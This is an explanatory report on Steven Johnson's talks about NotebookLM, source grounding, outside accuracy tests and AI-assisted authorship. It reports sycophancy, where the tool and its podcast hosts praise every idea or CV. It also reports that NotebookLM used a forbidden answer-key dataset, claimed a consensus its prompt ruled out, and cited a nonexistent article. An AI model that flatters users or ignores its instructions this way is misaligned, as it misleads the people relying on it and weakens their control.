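# Steven Johnson's interviews and talks on AI, trust and NotebookLM

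## Who is Steven Johnson, and how did he come to build NotebookLM?

Steven Johnson is an American writer of popular books on science, technology and the history of innovation. Since the summer of 2022 he has also worked at Google, where he helped create NotebookLM, a research tool that answers questions using documents the user supplies. Nearly all the interviews and talks in which Johnson has discussed the tool took place before Google renamed it Gemini Notebook on 16 July 2026. In them he repeatedly discusses whether people can trust a language model with facts, who the author is when AI helps with a book, and what happens to study and office work when software does much of the reading.

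He has published 14 books, according to *Steven Johnson*, a short biography on the 2025 website of the TEDAI conference in San Francisco, and has presented two television series. *The Ghost Map* is about cholera in Victorian London, and *The Infernal Machine* (2024) is about anarchists and detectives in the age of dynamite. The book closest to his later work is *Where Good Ideas Come From* (2010), which argues, in The Chronicle of Higher Education's summary, that creativity owes less to the solitary genius than to interactions among people and networks. Johnson also argues that only certain ideas are within reach at any moment, a notion he took from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who named it "the adjacent possible". These beliefs give a writer a practical reason to care how he stores what he reads.

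Johnson had been interested in software for organizing notes since college. In *Project Tailwind*, a May 2023 post in his newsletter, he wrote that he lost countless hours of his sophomore year to building a system for his notes in HyperCard, Apple's early software for linking cards of text and pictures. Later he became an evangelist for DEVONthink, a program that stores notes and quotations and suggests which ones resemble each other. Seliger (2010), in *Where Good Ideas Come From*, a blog post about Johnson's book of that name, wrote that Johnson's essay on DEVONthink, "Tool for Thought", had changed the way he worked and that he urged his better students to read it. Johnson also helped launch Findings, a web app for research notes, and kept a "spark file" of stray ideas for almost twenty years. The show notes for his June 2026 interview on the podcast Future Around & Find Out mention tens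 of thousands of quotations. The older software could find a note but could not answer a question about several hundred of them at once.

### The 2022 article

The article that took Johnson to Google began in the summer of 2021, when he heard Greg Brockman of OpenAI describe the company's odd mixture of non-profit and for-profit. He sold *The New York Times Magazine* a story about that structure. In October he got access to GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word and writes by doing so repeatedly. He compared the experience to first seeing the web, according to Freethink's *Google AI exec*, the transcript of a live event in May 2025. The story grew into a much longer essay, and OpenAI's structure became one part of it.

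"A.I. Is Mastering Language. Should We Trust What It Says?" appeared on 15 April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. In *The Writing On The Wall*, the newsletter that accompanied it, Johnson listed four themes: how next-word prediction works, whether a model can gain any understanding of the world from the statistics of language, whether its training data makes bias and fabrication inevitable, and what kind of organisation should release such a model.

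The newsletter also includes a comparison that Johnson left out of the article. A *New Yorker* writer had given GPT-2, the previous model, the opening of an old profile of Ernest Hemingway, and GPT-2 continued it with a tiny cow and a puddle of red gravy in the front yard. Johnson gave GPT-3 the same opening, and it produced a passable magazine profile, with breakfast at the Algonquin and an evening at the Stork Club. He remarked that the model had presumably made those details up. A false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

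Johnson remembers the reaction to the article as a low point in his career. He told the Freethink audience that Twitter was full of people calling him naive and saying he had fallen for the hype. In the Vergecast episode *The chatbot becomes the teacher* (2024), he acknowledged that many readers had liked the piece, but said he was too conflict-averse to enjoy its publication. The host, David Pierce, also remembered the hostile responses. Others were calmer, including Wladawsky-Berger (2022), who discussed the article on his blog alongside that year's AI Index, which had found that models passed human baselines on several language tasks.

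Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and the best-known critic of Johnson's article, made an argument that went beyond "He fell for the hype". She published a reply titled "Resist the Urge to be Impressed", which New Savanna (2022), a blog post on the article, linked to. Her general case was already in print, and Johnson had discussed it in the article. Bender (2023), a set of lecture slides, describes a language model as capturing how likely a string of words is, given some collection of text. She argues that the model has only form to work with, meaning which words turn up near which others, and no access to what the words are about. Her phrase "stochastic parrot" describes a system that stitches forms together by probability "without any reference to meaning", in the definition that Languagehat reproduced. If she is right, fluency is no evidence of understanding, and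 the same process produces both true and false sentences. The step from red gravy to the Stork Club should then put a reader on guard, because the invention has become harder to spot.

Johnson was right early on that the technology would matter. New Savanna granted that GPT-3 might mark a "phase shift" but doubted that the methods of the day would carry the field much further, a doubt that now looks wrong. Bender's point is harder to dismiss because it concerns what a model's output is, not how useful people find it. Johnson concedes part of it. He said on The Vergecast that a model does not understand a book in the sense that involves an inner life, though it is "doing the thing that human understanding does".

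His later retellings emphasise the half of the article that later events have supported. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 829 transcript* (2025), the host Leo Laporte had to remind him that the headline had asked about trust. Johnson answered that much depends on which body of knowledge one gives the model. By then he had spent three years working on NotebookLM, which is built on that idea.

By Johnson's account at the Freethink event, two people at Google Labs, a newly revived division for quick experiments with new technology, had read the article with more sympathy. Clay Bavor, who then ran Labs, thought of inviting Johnson to give an inspirational talk. Josh Woodward, who runs it now, suggested asking him to build the research tool he had wanted all his life. Labs wanted to try involving a member of the relevant profession from the start of a project, such as a musician for a music product,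 and Johnson was the test case. He joined part-time as a visiting scholar, expecting only to make a prototype and meet some interesting people.

### What the tool does

A historian who wants to write about the Apollo programme might open a new notebook, NotebookLM's term for a collection of sources and the chats and notes that come out of it. She loads transcripts of interviews with astronauts and flight directors. Johnson keeps a notebook like this, with almost a million words of NASA oral history. The tool produces a summary and suggests some questions, but she asks instead for every passage where the astronauts show some feeling about one another. She gets a list with a quotation for each, and links called inline citations throughout the text. When she rests the cursor on a citation, she sees the passage offered as support. Clicking it opens the transcript at that place, so she can read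 the surrounding text and decide whether the summary was fair.

In Johnson's example, if she then asks about Taylor Swift, the tool should reply that her sources do not discuss Taylor Swift. This illustrates the restriction, because the underlying model's training data certainly included material about Swift.

Johnson calls the approach of making a model answer from documents the user has supplied "source grounding". In his April 2022 newsletter, he had imagined training a private GPT-3 on everything a person had read and written. NotebookLM aims for something similar at lower cost, without retraining the model. The software gives the model text from the sources along with the question, and the model uses that text to write its answer.

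A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at one time. University of Virginia's *NotebookLM*, a campus guide, gives the figure as up to a million tokens, the words and word-fragments in which models measure text. A million English words come to roughly 1.3 million tokens, so an archive the size of Johnson's NASA notebook would probably exceed that limit. The standard way to handle a larger collection is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which software selects the relevant passages and gives the model only those.

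Johnson uses "RAG" and "source grounding" almost interchangeably, and told The Vergecast that he simply thought "source grounding", his own term, was a better name. The distinction is still useful, because source grounding is the aim and RAG is one way to achieve it. If RAG doesn't retrieve the decisive passage, the model can't use it, however faithful it is to the passages it does receive.

A large context window also lets users ask questions that can't be answered from selected snippets. When Johnson first got a long-context version of Gemini, Google's family of models, he loaded the whole manuscript of *The Infernal Machine*, which was still unpublished and so absent from the training data. He asked for four places where the author withholds information to create suspense, and for the later passages that supply it. The first example was the one he would have picked himself, a ticking suitcase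 in the preface that goes unexplained for 200 pages. This is weak evidence of general ability, since Johnson was judging a single test on his own book, but it is a good illustration of what a large window is for, because a keyword search can't find information that a passage leaves out.

### From "Talk to a Small Corpus" to Gemini Notebook

Google already had the central idea for NotebookLM when Johnson arrived. A prototype called "Talk to a Small Corpus" was about a month old, and in August 2022, on what he recalls as his fifth day, he was using it to ask questions about his own book *Wonderland*. Gartenberg (2025) reports in *The inside story of building NotebookLM*, Google's own account, that four or five people worked part-time and had a first prototype in six weeks.

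Podcast hosts sometimes introduce Johnson as NotebookLM's co-founder. He served as a demanding first user and an editor, while engineers wrote the code. He pushed the design towards a writer's research, and he wrote in its style guide that the model should not speak in the first person or pretend to be anyone's friend. Raiza Martin, the product manager, saw before he did that people would want the tool to produce finished documents, such as a list of common questions for new employees. She also set up the online forum where the team learned that Dungeons & Dragons players were loading their invented worlds into notebooks.

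Google showed the tool publicly in May 2023 as Project Tailwind. On 12 July, Google renamed it NotebookLM and opened it to a small group in the United States. At that point it could read only Google Docs. In the launch post, *Introducing NotebookLM*, Martin and Johnson (2023) wrote that source grounding "does seem to reduce" the risk of hallucination, but told users to check answers against the originals. NotebookLM became generally available in the United States on 8 December, as Johnson and Martin (2023) announced in *NotebookLM adds more than a dozen new features*, and the team moved it to Gemini 1.0 the same month.

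By Johnson's account, NotebookLM did not yet work very well. He said on TWiT that the team had designed an interface for models that did not exist, and accepted that the app would be "kind of B for a while". That changed with Gemini 1.5 in the late spring of 2024, when a colleague stopped him in a hallway to say that Notebook finally worked. The new model had a bigger context window and let the team open the product to other countries. On 6 June, the day Every published *Is NotebookLM—Google's Research Assistant—the Ultimate Tool for Thought?* (2024), the team released a new version that put inline citations throughout the answers.

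NotebookLM became famous in September 2024 with Audio Overviews, which turn a notebook's sources into a podcast-style conversation between two artificial voices. *Saturday Night Live* soon made fun of them. Another team in Labs had made the prototype, a children's science show whose host introduced himself as Captain Kinetic. It broke every rule in Johnson's style guide, but he says he came round to the idea within minutes because some people understand things best by listening.

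NotebookLM can now do more than it could when Johnson first described it. In September 2024 he said its ability to find new material for a notebook was "exactly zero"; by July 2025 it could search the web for sources and offer them for approval. Woodward's *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (2026) presents the renaming as a new label on "the same standalone product", but the product has changed more than that suggests. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google rebrands NotebookLM as Gemini Notebook, focusing on ecosystem and accessibility* (2026), it now runs on Gemini 3.5, and each notebook gets a cloud computer on which the model can write and run code, starting with the most expensive subscriptions. Johnson's 2024 remarks about what the tool does with "your sources" therefore describe a much simpler product.

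### Where he has spoken, and for whom

Johnson has told parts of this story many times, including in the interviews already named. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, pointed readers to another, a 35-minute conversation on *Hard Fork*, the *New York Times* technology podcast. The archive of Johnson's newsletter, *Adjacent Possible*, includes an award speech at the University of Pennsylvania.

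| Date | Occasion | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2024 | *AI & I*, podcast from Every | Using NotebookLM to look for his next book |
| 22 September 2024 | The Vergecast | His recruitment, citations, Audio Overviews |
| Late September 2024 | *Hard Fork* | NotebookLM and its Audio Overviews |
| October 2024 | Pioneer Award speech, University of Pennsylvania | Progress and the "compressed 21st century" |
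| 29 May 2025 | Freethink event, San Francisco | The 2022 article, AI in research and writing |
| 23 July 2025 | *Intelligent Machines*, podcast from TWiT | History of the product, ready-made notebooks |
| June 2026 | Future Around & Find Out | Writing with AI, "cognitive uploading" |

He also gave Scientific American an interview for *Will AI Audio Replace Podcasts?*, talked about craft in How I Write's *Steven Johnson*, and appeared on a podcast by Google, his employer, in *NotebookLM elevates your understanding of anything*.

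In every interview about NotebookLM, Johnson speaks as a Google employee about a product he helped make. When he announced Project Tailwind, he told his readers that he had stopped writing journalism about current technology for other publications to avoid a conflict of interest. He still has a stake in the product, which makes him a weak source on how accurate it is or how it compares with its rivals, though he is a good one on what the team intended and how he works. On The Vergecast, for example, he described internal tests with steadily improving results but gave no figures. His admissions of the product's faults deserve more credit because they go against his interest. In July 2025, he told TWiT's listeners that he did not yet trust NotebookLM's judgment of his ideas because it tended to love all of them.

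## Does Johnson think language models can be trusted?

Johnson trusts a language model to report facts if it has good documents to work from and the reader can check its answers against them, but he doesn't trust it to judge whether an idea is good. His confidence about facts rests on an argument about how people use NotebookLM, and outside researchers have now tested much of that argument.

### The argument for source grounding

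Johnson's argument begins with the user, who chooses the sources. On The Vergecast in September 2024, he described them as material that matters to the user personally and that the user has some reason to trust. Choosing the sources makes the user partly responsible for whether the model's answers are true, because the model will base its answers on a bad document if the user loads one.

Google then trains and instructs the model to keep to those documents. The training includes many examples in which a model must answer a question using only a given document, and Johnson's team contributed some of them to Gemini. Because of the instruction, a user who asks about Taylor Swift in a notebook about NASA should get no answer. Johnson said the tool behaves this way "in general", and sometimes "to a fault", since a researcher may well want some outside knowledge.

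Finally, inline citations let the reader check each statement. The host, David Pierce, asked whether that was enough, and Johnson conceded that it would not be if the model were "hallucinating wildly". Citations help when errors are rare, but if half the sentences in an answer were false, the reader would have to do the research again. Johnson's argument therefore depends on how often the model makes errors, and he did not give a rate.

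Johnson has given only his impressions of how often NotebookLM makes things up. In 2024 he said that he "rarely" saw it "just wildly hallucinate something". In July 2025 Leo Laporte of TWiT suggested that the tool couldn't make things up, and Johnson corrected him, saying it was "less likely to make stuff up". He added that he "very rarely" found "classic hallucinations", so his position had barely changed in ten months. The words "wildly" and "classic" describe errors such as invented facts or nonexistent books, and a tool can avoid those while still making many less obvious mistakes.

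Johnson's most striking evidence is his test on the manuscript of *The Infernal Machine*, in which the model found the ticking suitcase. He wanted a harder test than the usual "needle in a haystack", where a researcher plants an odd line in a long text such as *Moby-Dick* and asks the model to find it. A model can pass that test by spotting one sentence, but to explain the suitcase it has to connect two distant passages. Johnson acknowledged that the training data probably included the historical facts, though not his way of telling them.

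Even a model that succeeded only half the time would have had a 50% chance of producing the success Johnson describes. Most people also ask a model about documents because they haven't read them, so they couldn't check its answer as he did.

### What independent tests have found

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested NotebookLM, ChatGPT and Gemini on a task a reporter might give them. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, nearly all of them news articles and legal papers. Their five questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to specific points in individual court cases. They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents loaded, except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100. One researcher read the answers sentence by sentence, and an answer counted as faulty if it contained even one unsupported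 statement.

NotebookLM gave 2 faulty answers out of 15, or 13%. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave faulty answers 40% of the time. The researchers ran the tests in July and August 2025, using the version of NotebookLM that came with a Google AI Pro subscription. NotebookLM and Gemini are both Google products built on the same family of models, so the gap between them suggests that the way NotebookLM handles documents helps, though the study's design can't prove it. Because the sample is only 15 answers, NotebookLM's true rate of faulty answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

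The kind of error matters as much as the number. Hagar and colleagues found that the tools seldom invented people or figures. More often, they described a document's intended audience without evidence or presented a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers as fact. These results are consistent with Johnson's statement that he very rarely sees a classic hallucination, but a journalist who printed the senator's opinion as fact would still have to publish a correction.

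Quotations allow a stricter test, because software can compare them with the original letter by letter. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari (2026) asked NotebookLM, then running on Gemini 3, for the positions of Italy's parliamentary groups on 15 topics. Each notebook held about 300 extracts from the parliamentary record, half of them chosen as distractions. About 5% of NotebookLM's quotations did not match the record word for word. The researchers were comparing it with their own system, which scored perfectly because its language model leaves placeholders for quotations and ordinary software pastes in the original text. They therefore had an interest in the result, but exact matching leaves little room for favouritism.

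In the newest and least flattering test, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used NotebookLM in July and August 2026, when it ran on Gemini 3.5. They loaded 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe, and asked for a supporting quotation from each. NotebookLM supplied 101, of which 94 were exact and 7 dropped or changed words without marking the change. Two general-purpose agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, made no quotation errors with the same files. Each tool had only one run, on one subject, but a product sold on its fidelity to sources should not come last on this measure.

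Small error rates add up over a long answer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a briefing makes 20 claims and each is 98% likely to be right, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are right is about 67%, so about one briefing in three would contain a mistake. Real errors are probably less independent. Hagar and colleagues found that NotebookLM's faulty answers averaged three errors each, and if errors cluster like this, more briefings have no errors and the faulty ones have more. Either way, the reader does not know which claims are wrong and has to check them all.

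### Where errors get in

Grounding cannot correct an error in the source. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, gives the example of the AI summaries in Google Search, a separate product, which cited as fact an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers. Al Kalbani and colleagues found an error that only a specialist would notice. One of their three tools described the Spanish plume as a warm, moist layer, as several of the articles do, but the original 1968 definition describes warm, dry air above a moist layer.

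In 2024 Johnson could answer that users picked their own sources and knew what they were. That answer became weaker once NotebookLM began to find sources itself, because approving a list of articles gives much less assurance than knowing the documents. Johnson told TWiT that he had researched the launch of Steve Jobs's NeXT computer by typing in the subject and accepting all of the ten or so articles the tool proposed, and that he had a briefing in ten seconds. Laporte had done much the same that morning for stablecoins. Either man could have unticked any article he doubted, but neither described reading the articles before adding them.

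The search did help Johnson find the computer's original brochure through a citation, and he used the brochure in his newsletter. But when Al Kalbani and colleagues used the search, NotebookLM drew on the public dataset that contained their answer key, though they had told it not to. It also reported an article that does not exist, under the identifier of an unrelated paper.

In July 2025, Johnson proposed another solution, letting an expert choose the sources. Google had just released a set of ready-made notebooks, including one built from Arthur Brooks's *Atlantic* columns on happiness. Johnson argued that people seeking advice on a career change want an answer from a specialist they trust, not an average of everything ever written. This approach makes a person responsible for the sources again, but only on subjects that someone has curated.

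Retrieval can go wrong even when the sources are good. Lin and Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Source-Based Large Language Models for Preclinical Dermatology Education*, tested the free December 2024 version of NotebookLM on 121 multiple-choice questions from a bank used to prepare for American medical exams. They loaded 884 pages of medical students' study guides and asked every question three times. NotebookLM got 74% right, while ChatGPT-4o Mini got 84% without the notes. NotebookLM's score fell from 89% on fairly easy questions to 58% on hard ones. Lin and Cho suspect that the hard questions left out keywords that would have led the software to the right page. Gaps in the students' notes could also explain some of the drop.

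Missed passages are a particular problem when the user wants a complete list, as Johnson did when he searched his NASA interviews for moments of feeling. The search took about 45 seconds and replaced what he estimated was 40 hours' work, but the notebook is probably too large for the model to read whole. Johnson can use the citations to confirm every passage on the list, but to find out what is missing he would have to put in the 40 hours. He can narrow the search by deselecting irrelevant sources, but only if he knows which ones are irrelevant.

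Outsiders can't easily diagnose such failures either. *MedDiscover*, a paper about a question-answering system for metabolomics, could not score NotebookLM's grounding because the tool does not show which passages it retrieved.

The model can also have the right passage and misread its role in the article. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked the tools to separate the 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume from the 84 that only mention it. NotebookLM recognised all 18, but it also put 65 of the other 84 in the same group. A student could therefore greatly overestimate how much scientists have written on the subject, even if NotebookLM quoted those articles accurately.

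A citation may also fail to support its sentence. When the same researchers asked for a written review of the 102 articles, NotebookLM used two direct quotations and got the references for both wrong. It credited one to a 2024 article on windstorms in France, but the sentence comes from a referee's comments on the manuscript, so the tool presumably took it from outside the collection. It credited the other to the right article but gave the wrong page number. As Johnson says, readers who click through will catch mistakes like these, but that doesn't help anyone who takes the presence of a citation as proof.

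The refusals are less dependable than the Taylor Swift example suggests. Lin and Cho ran their exam a second time with a blank page as NotebookLM's only source. A tool that kept strictly to its sources would have declined every question. NotebookLM chose an answer in 325 of 363 attempts, about 90%, and was right on two-thirds of the questions. The researchers asked again, up to three times, whenever it failed to choose, so it may have declined more often at first. They also used a version that is now two years old. Still, the result fits Johnson's phrase "in general", because the instruction to stay within the sources made the model less likely to use outside knowledge but did not prevent it.

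### Facts and opinions

Johnson is much more doubtful about the tool's opinions. He complained that it loved all his ideas, a problem known as sycophancy, in which a model praises or agrees with its user when the user deserves criticism. He told TWiT that he would like to suggest an idea and learn which part needed more work. He blamed the way companies train models to be helpful, since real help is sometimes unwelcome. He was unsure whether he wanted this fixed, though, and was happy to do the judging himself and let the tool organise the material.

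This division of labour makes sense because his safeguards work only for facts. A reader can check a date or a quotation by opening the passage it came from, but a remark like "I love that idea" has no source to check.

Al Kalbani and colleagues found a similar split when two experts rated the written reviews without knowing which tool had produced which. The experts gave NotebookLM 4.2 and 3.7 out of 5 for accuracy, but only 3.4 and 2.3 for insight. NotebookLM also reported an "absolute consensus" among the articles, although the prompt had forbidden it to claim a consensus that the sources did not demonstrate. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt may partly explain the low marks for insight, because it penalised errors and never asked for interpretation.

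### The rule against friendliness, and the podcast hosts

Over Christmas 2022, Johnson spent long hours with an internal version of Bard, Google's early chatbot. When he mentioned that he was the author of *The Ghost Map*, Bard apologised for not having recognised him. Johnson found this uncanny, and told The Vergecast that the model was "play acting" an embarrassment it could not feel. His style guide for NotebookLM ruled out such expressions of feeling, including "I'm so sorry" and "I'd be delighted to help you". There is a good argument for the rule, because a machine that sounds like a considerate person encourages people to trust it regardless of its accuracy.

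The hosts of Audio Overviews constantly break the rule by saying "I", joking and finishing each other's sentences. Johnson explained that the software drafts a script, fills in the details, revises it, and then adds "disfluencies", the overlaps and broken phrases of real speech. The voices come from a model trained on many hours of conversation between two real people. When Pierce pointed out that this fitted the house style badly, Johnson replied that nobody would listen to two voices without personalities. By 2025 he was wondering whether the original rule had been a mistake, since some users may like a friendlier tool.

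His defence is reasonable as far as style goes, but the audio also removes the safeguards his case for trust depends on. Someone listening on a walk has no citation to click, and the hosts will talk about anything. In *AI-generated podcasts*, Rettberg (2025) generated 20 podcasts from a PDF of one blank page. In one, the hosts read out an ominous quotation, which the model had made up, about a "conduit" that must remain hidden. In another, a host described being so absorbed in her phone that she had walked past a friend.

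Errors about real documents are more worrying because they are harder to notice. Rettberg also uploaded papers from a September 2024 faculty board meeting at the University of Bergen, where she works. The hosts said the university was "here in the US" and relied on tuition fees. Public universities in Norway charge European students no tuition and get most of their income from the government. The model had evidently described the finances of an American university instead, and the hosts' cheerful delivery gave no hint of the error to listeners who could not read the Norwegian original.

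Some additions are true but do not come from the source. *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy, 2026) cites an Audio Overview of "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. The hosts correctly mentioned ChatGPT as part of that paper's legacy, but ChatGPT did not exist in 2017. This is a single example, and Dutta and colleagues measured error rates only for other models, but it shows how a listener can lose track of which claims come from the document and which come from the model's own knowledge.

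The hosts are also sycophantic in their own way. Johnson remarked soon after the launch that people were uploading their CVs and hearing two enthusiastic strangers praise them. Rettberg found the hosts just as enthusiastic about everything she gave them. They never objected to a claim in a source, even one from an 1817 chemistry textbook.

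## Who is the author when AI helps with a book?

Johnson thinks a writer who works as he does is still the author, because the key ideas come either from the writer or from other people's books. His main example is a book he has not written yet, about the California Gold Rush. In 2025 he showed his early experiments to Bill Wasik, his long-time editor, who described them that June in an essay on AI and history for *The New York Times Magazine*. *Machine Readable*, Johnson's newsletter post from the following week, quoted the essay at length and replied to some writers who disliked the idea.

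### The Gold Rush notebook

Johnson keeps a notebook called "The Next Book" for subjects that might become books, though most don't. Late one night in 2024 he got curious about the movement against nuclear power in the 1960s and 1970s, so he loaded two Wikipedia pages and asked for promising storylines before reading either.

Johnson went further with his Gold Rush project. He loaded NotebookLM with passages he had highlighted in H. W. Brands's *The Age of Gold*, and then with *Discovery of the Yosemite* by Lafayette Bunnell, a member of the militia that rode into the Yosemite Valley in 1851. Johnson had read both books in full and wished the *Times* had made that clearer. He also added two public-domain accounts of the Ahwahneechee, the people the militia drove out of the valley.

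Johnson told the tool who he was to give it some sense of the books he writes. Then he asked what the two accounts of the Ahwahneechee included that Brands and Bunnell did not. According to its answer, one of them included short biographies, while Brands and Bunnell tended to treat the Ahwahneechee as "a tribal mass". The answer listed some names, including Maria Lebrado, a granddaughter of the chief, Teneiya. Johnson asked about her and got nearly 600 words. She was one of 72 people forced out of the valley in March 1851, and she returned near the end of her life. Johnson immediately thought of the film *Titanic*, in which an old woman's return to the scene opens the story of her youth.

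Johnson chose the sources, thought of the question, recognised a good character and saw how she could open the book. He describes NotebookLM as a "conduit" between what he knows and what the sources contain. That understates the help he got, because the remark about the tribal mass is a judgment about several texts, and Johnson doesn't claim to have made it himself. The book would still be his, since research assistants and editors often make such remarks and are thanked in the acknowledgements. He also has to remember that comparing four documents can't reveal what all four leave out, and that his two additions are accounts of the Ahwahneechee written by other people.

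Johnson later tried a stranger plan, in which the first chapter would start a million years before the Gold Rush, the second 100,000 years before, the third 10,000, and so on. He asked NotebookLM which events would go in each chapter, to see whether the plan worked before committing to it. He finds such experiments valuable only when he has explained what kind of book he wants and collected an unusual set of sources. Otherwise the model gives what he calls its "average" response.

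Johnson also often asks the model for the most surprising fact in a collection, given the information it has about him. This works because his own notes are among the sources. Purohit (2024), in *Inside the Pod*, reported that Johnson's first notebook held about 7,000 quotations, which he began collecting in 1999. He now highlights passages on an e-reader and exports them through Readwise, a service that collects highlights. But NotebookLM had difficulty finding any pattern when summarising one large batch of unrelated quotations, which amused Johnson.

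### From finding passages to working on paragraphs

In 2024 Johnson mostly described NotebookLM as a way to find and organise material. For a demonstration that June on Every's podcast, he used 200,000 words of NASA transcripts and his own reading notes to look for a story in the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967. He told The Vergecast in September that he didn't need to read the whole archive, only the parts about the fire, so he asked the tool where to start. (The machine-made transcript wrongly calls it the Apollo 13 fire.)

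David Pierce asked Johnson whether it felt like cheating to consult a computer about his next book. Johnson said the question was easy for now, because a model told to choose a subject and write the book "wouldn't be good enough". Pierce told him to come back in two years.

By May 2025 Johnson was calling the work "a kind of duet". He would ask how a book on the anti-nuclear movement might open, get several possibilities, and pursue the one he liked. "It's not like it's writing the opening scene for me yet," he said at the Freethink event. But the timestamps in Every's *Transcript* (2024) show that the Apollo demonstration had ended with NotebookLM generating an opening script for a documentary. Since the tool could already produce that kind of text, the change since then is partly in how much of it he wants.

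In June 2026, his interview on Future Around & Find Out included a segment titled "Paragraph by paragraph: a new kind of writing". The title could describe a model that drafts each paragraph or one that only comments on his. *Cognitive Uploading*, an essay that followed the interview, is more specific, but it describes the ideal way for a student to write a research paper. The student drafts everything herself and consults the AI throughout to check facts, suggest alternative phrasing and follow up new leads. Johnson compares this to working with a good editor. He would happily ask an editor for other ways to handle a tricky transition, but he would never ask one to write the whole essay.

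Johnson uses AI for jobs such as building timelines, comparing documents, checking a draft against its sources and finding what he has missed. *The Infernal Machine* drew on about 500 newspaper articles, and he spent many hours putting the events in order, which he calls the worst part of the work. He still reads the main books, chooses the structure and makes the final judgment of what is good himself, partly because the model's feedback is flattering.

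This division blurs when a model suggests alternative phrasing, since a sentence that it rephrased and Johnson accepted is partly the model's. Writers have long lived with this ambiguity. The historian who writes Res Obscura, in *What is happening to writing?*, recalls a first job in 2007 "punching up" the rough drafts of a New York labour lawyer who was not a skilled stylist. Presumably people still considered the lawyer the author. The historian worries that this job no longer exists because AI does it.

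The June 2026 interview also covered whether readers need to know about such help. Neither *Machine Readable* nor *Cognitive Uploading* sets a rule. Johnson has been open about his method, which he let a magazine describe and writes about in his newsletter, but someone who picks up the finished book in a shop may have seen neither. Jamie Metzl, a novelist and futurist, went further and named GPT-5 as a co-author, according to The Creative Penn, a podcast for writers. Johnson's comparison with an editor suggests a reasonable standard. Most readers would want to know if an editor had written a whole chapter, though they don't expect a list of every transition the editor fixed.

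### What slow reading finds

Some writers dislike even careful use of AI. Wasik's essay quoted Stacy Schiff, the biographer of Cleopatra and Véra Nabokov, who said that turning to AI for structure was "less like a cheat than a deprivation", like getting someone else to eat your hot fudge sundae. Johnson mostly agrees. He loves working out the structure of a book and thinks it is among the things he does best, so it would make no sense to hand it over. He says NotebookLM assembles the ingredients and he still eats the sundae. Schiff could fairly answer that deciding what goes in each chapter is a good part of the pleasure.

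The journalist Ezra Klein objects to letting AI do the reading. In a conversation with David Perell that Johnson quotes, Klein said he used to think of knowledge as something you could download, as in *The Matrix*. He now thinks people learn by "grappling with the text" for hours and making their own connections. He thinks a summary is a disaster because the model "has no idea what I really wanted to know".

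Johnson accepts that there is "no replacement" for reading the core texts. He says he uses NotebookLM to help him read, not to read for him. In the Gold Rush project he used it to decide which books were worth his time, much as people use an index or the copy on a book jacket. He blames the interface for Klein's bad experience, since a better one would let Klein tell the model about his interests first. This answers only part of the complaint, because a reader can describe only the interests he already has, and Klein's point is that reading a book changes them.

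On The Vergecast, Johnson raised and rejected a related objection, that a writer who gets the relevant passages from a model at once may miss surprises found only by reading straight through. "It's just not true," he said, because the tool constantly shows him things and connections he hadn't thought of.

In *Machine Readable* he suggested that sceptics try it by loading drafts of a project, adding a dozen loosely related sources, asking for ten surprising connections, and then reading the new material. He considers this "a thousand times more effective" than wandering around library stacks, though the number is a figure of speech.

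Maria Lebrado is Johnson's best evidence. He had read Brands and Bunnell from cover to cover, and he found her only when he asked the tool about two sources he hadn't read. It got him to the right book sooner, which is useful, but anyone who read *The Ahwahneechees*, the source with the short biographies, would have found her too. The Apollo transcripts are a harder case for him, because if he reads only the passages about the fire, he can't know what he would have noticed in the rest.

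Johnson's claim to be reading alongside the tool also depends on whether he can read the sources. At the Freethink event, he described loading scans of handwritten French letters sent to Benjamin Franklin in the 1780s. NotebookLM put them in order and explained each one in English. A biographer who knew no French would have to rely on the tool to read the letters, and clicking on a citation to check it would lead to a page the biographer couldn't understand.

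### Books that readers own and books that models learned from

On copyright, Johnson holds that a person with the right to use a text may use it in NotebookLM. He told TWiT in July 2025 that he wanted Jeff Jarvis, one of the hosts, to be able to load quotations from books Jarvis had bought and "has the right to think with". He added that Google does not train its models on these uploads, which go into the context window and disappear at the end of the session. He said users would be able to opt out if that policy changed.

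Jarvis asked whether Random House would get mad at him if he shared the notebook. Johnson compared it to sharing a Google Doc full of quotations. The comparison is sensible for quotations but harder to apply to whole books, because buying a copy to read doesn't obviously include permission to share the text.

Google later approached publishers about using whole books. In August 2026, Johnson and Houghteling (2026) announced in *Expert Intelligence* that readers could add more than 100,000 titles to their notebooks if they owned them on Google Play. Anyone they share the notebook with has to buy their own copy to use the book. Penguin Random House is one of the participating publishers.

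None of this shows whether authors were paid for the text that trained the underlying model. Google could keep every upload private and pay publishers for every new sale without paying anyone for training data. Training data also matters to Johnson's claim that the ideas come from him or from the sources he has collected. He introduces himself to NotebookLM because the model already has some information about his books from its training data. Its answers therefore draw partly on writers whose work he never chose or loaded.

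A university teacher commenting on *Cognitive Uploading* asked whether the technology had "paid the authors for the data" it relies on. Neither that essay nor the August announcement answers the question. Johnson is unusually well placed to answer it, as both an author and an employee of the company that trained the model.

### The one-click Steven Johnson book

Peter Leyden, the host of the Freethink event, asked Steven Johnson whether people would one day order a book in his style and forget about him. Johnson called that "an imaginable future now". But he argued that a machine that could research and write a 300-page history in ten minutes would be close to superintelligence, and all of society would have to be restructured around it. In that case, he said, the fate of authors like him would be "the least of our problems".

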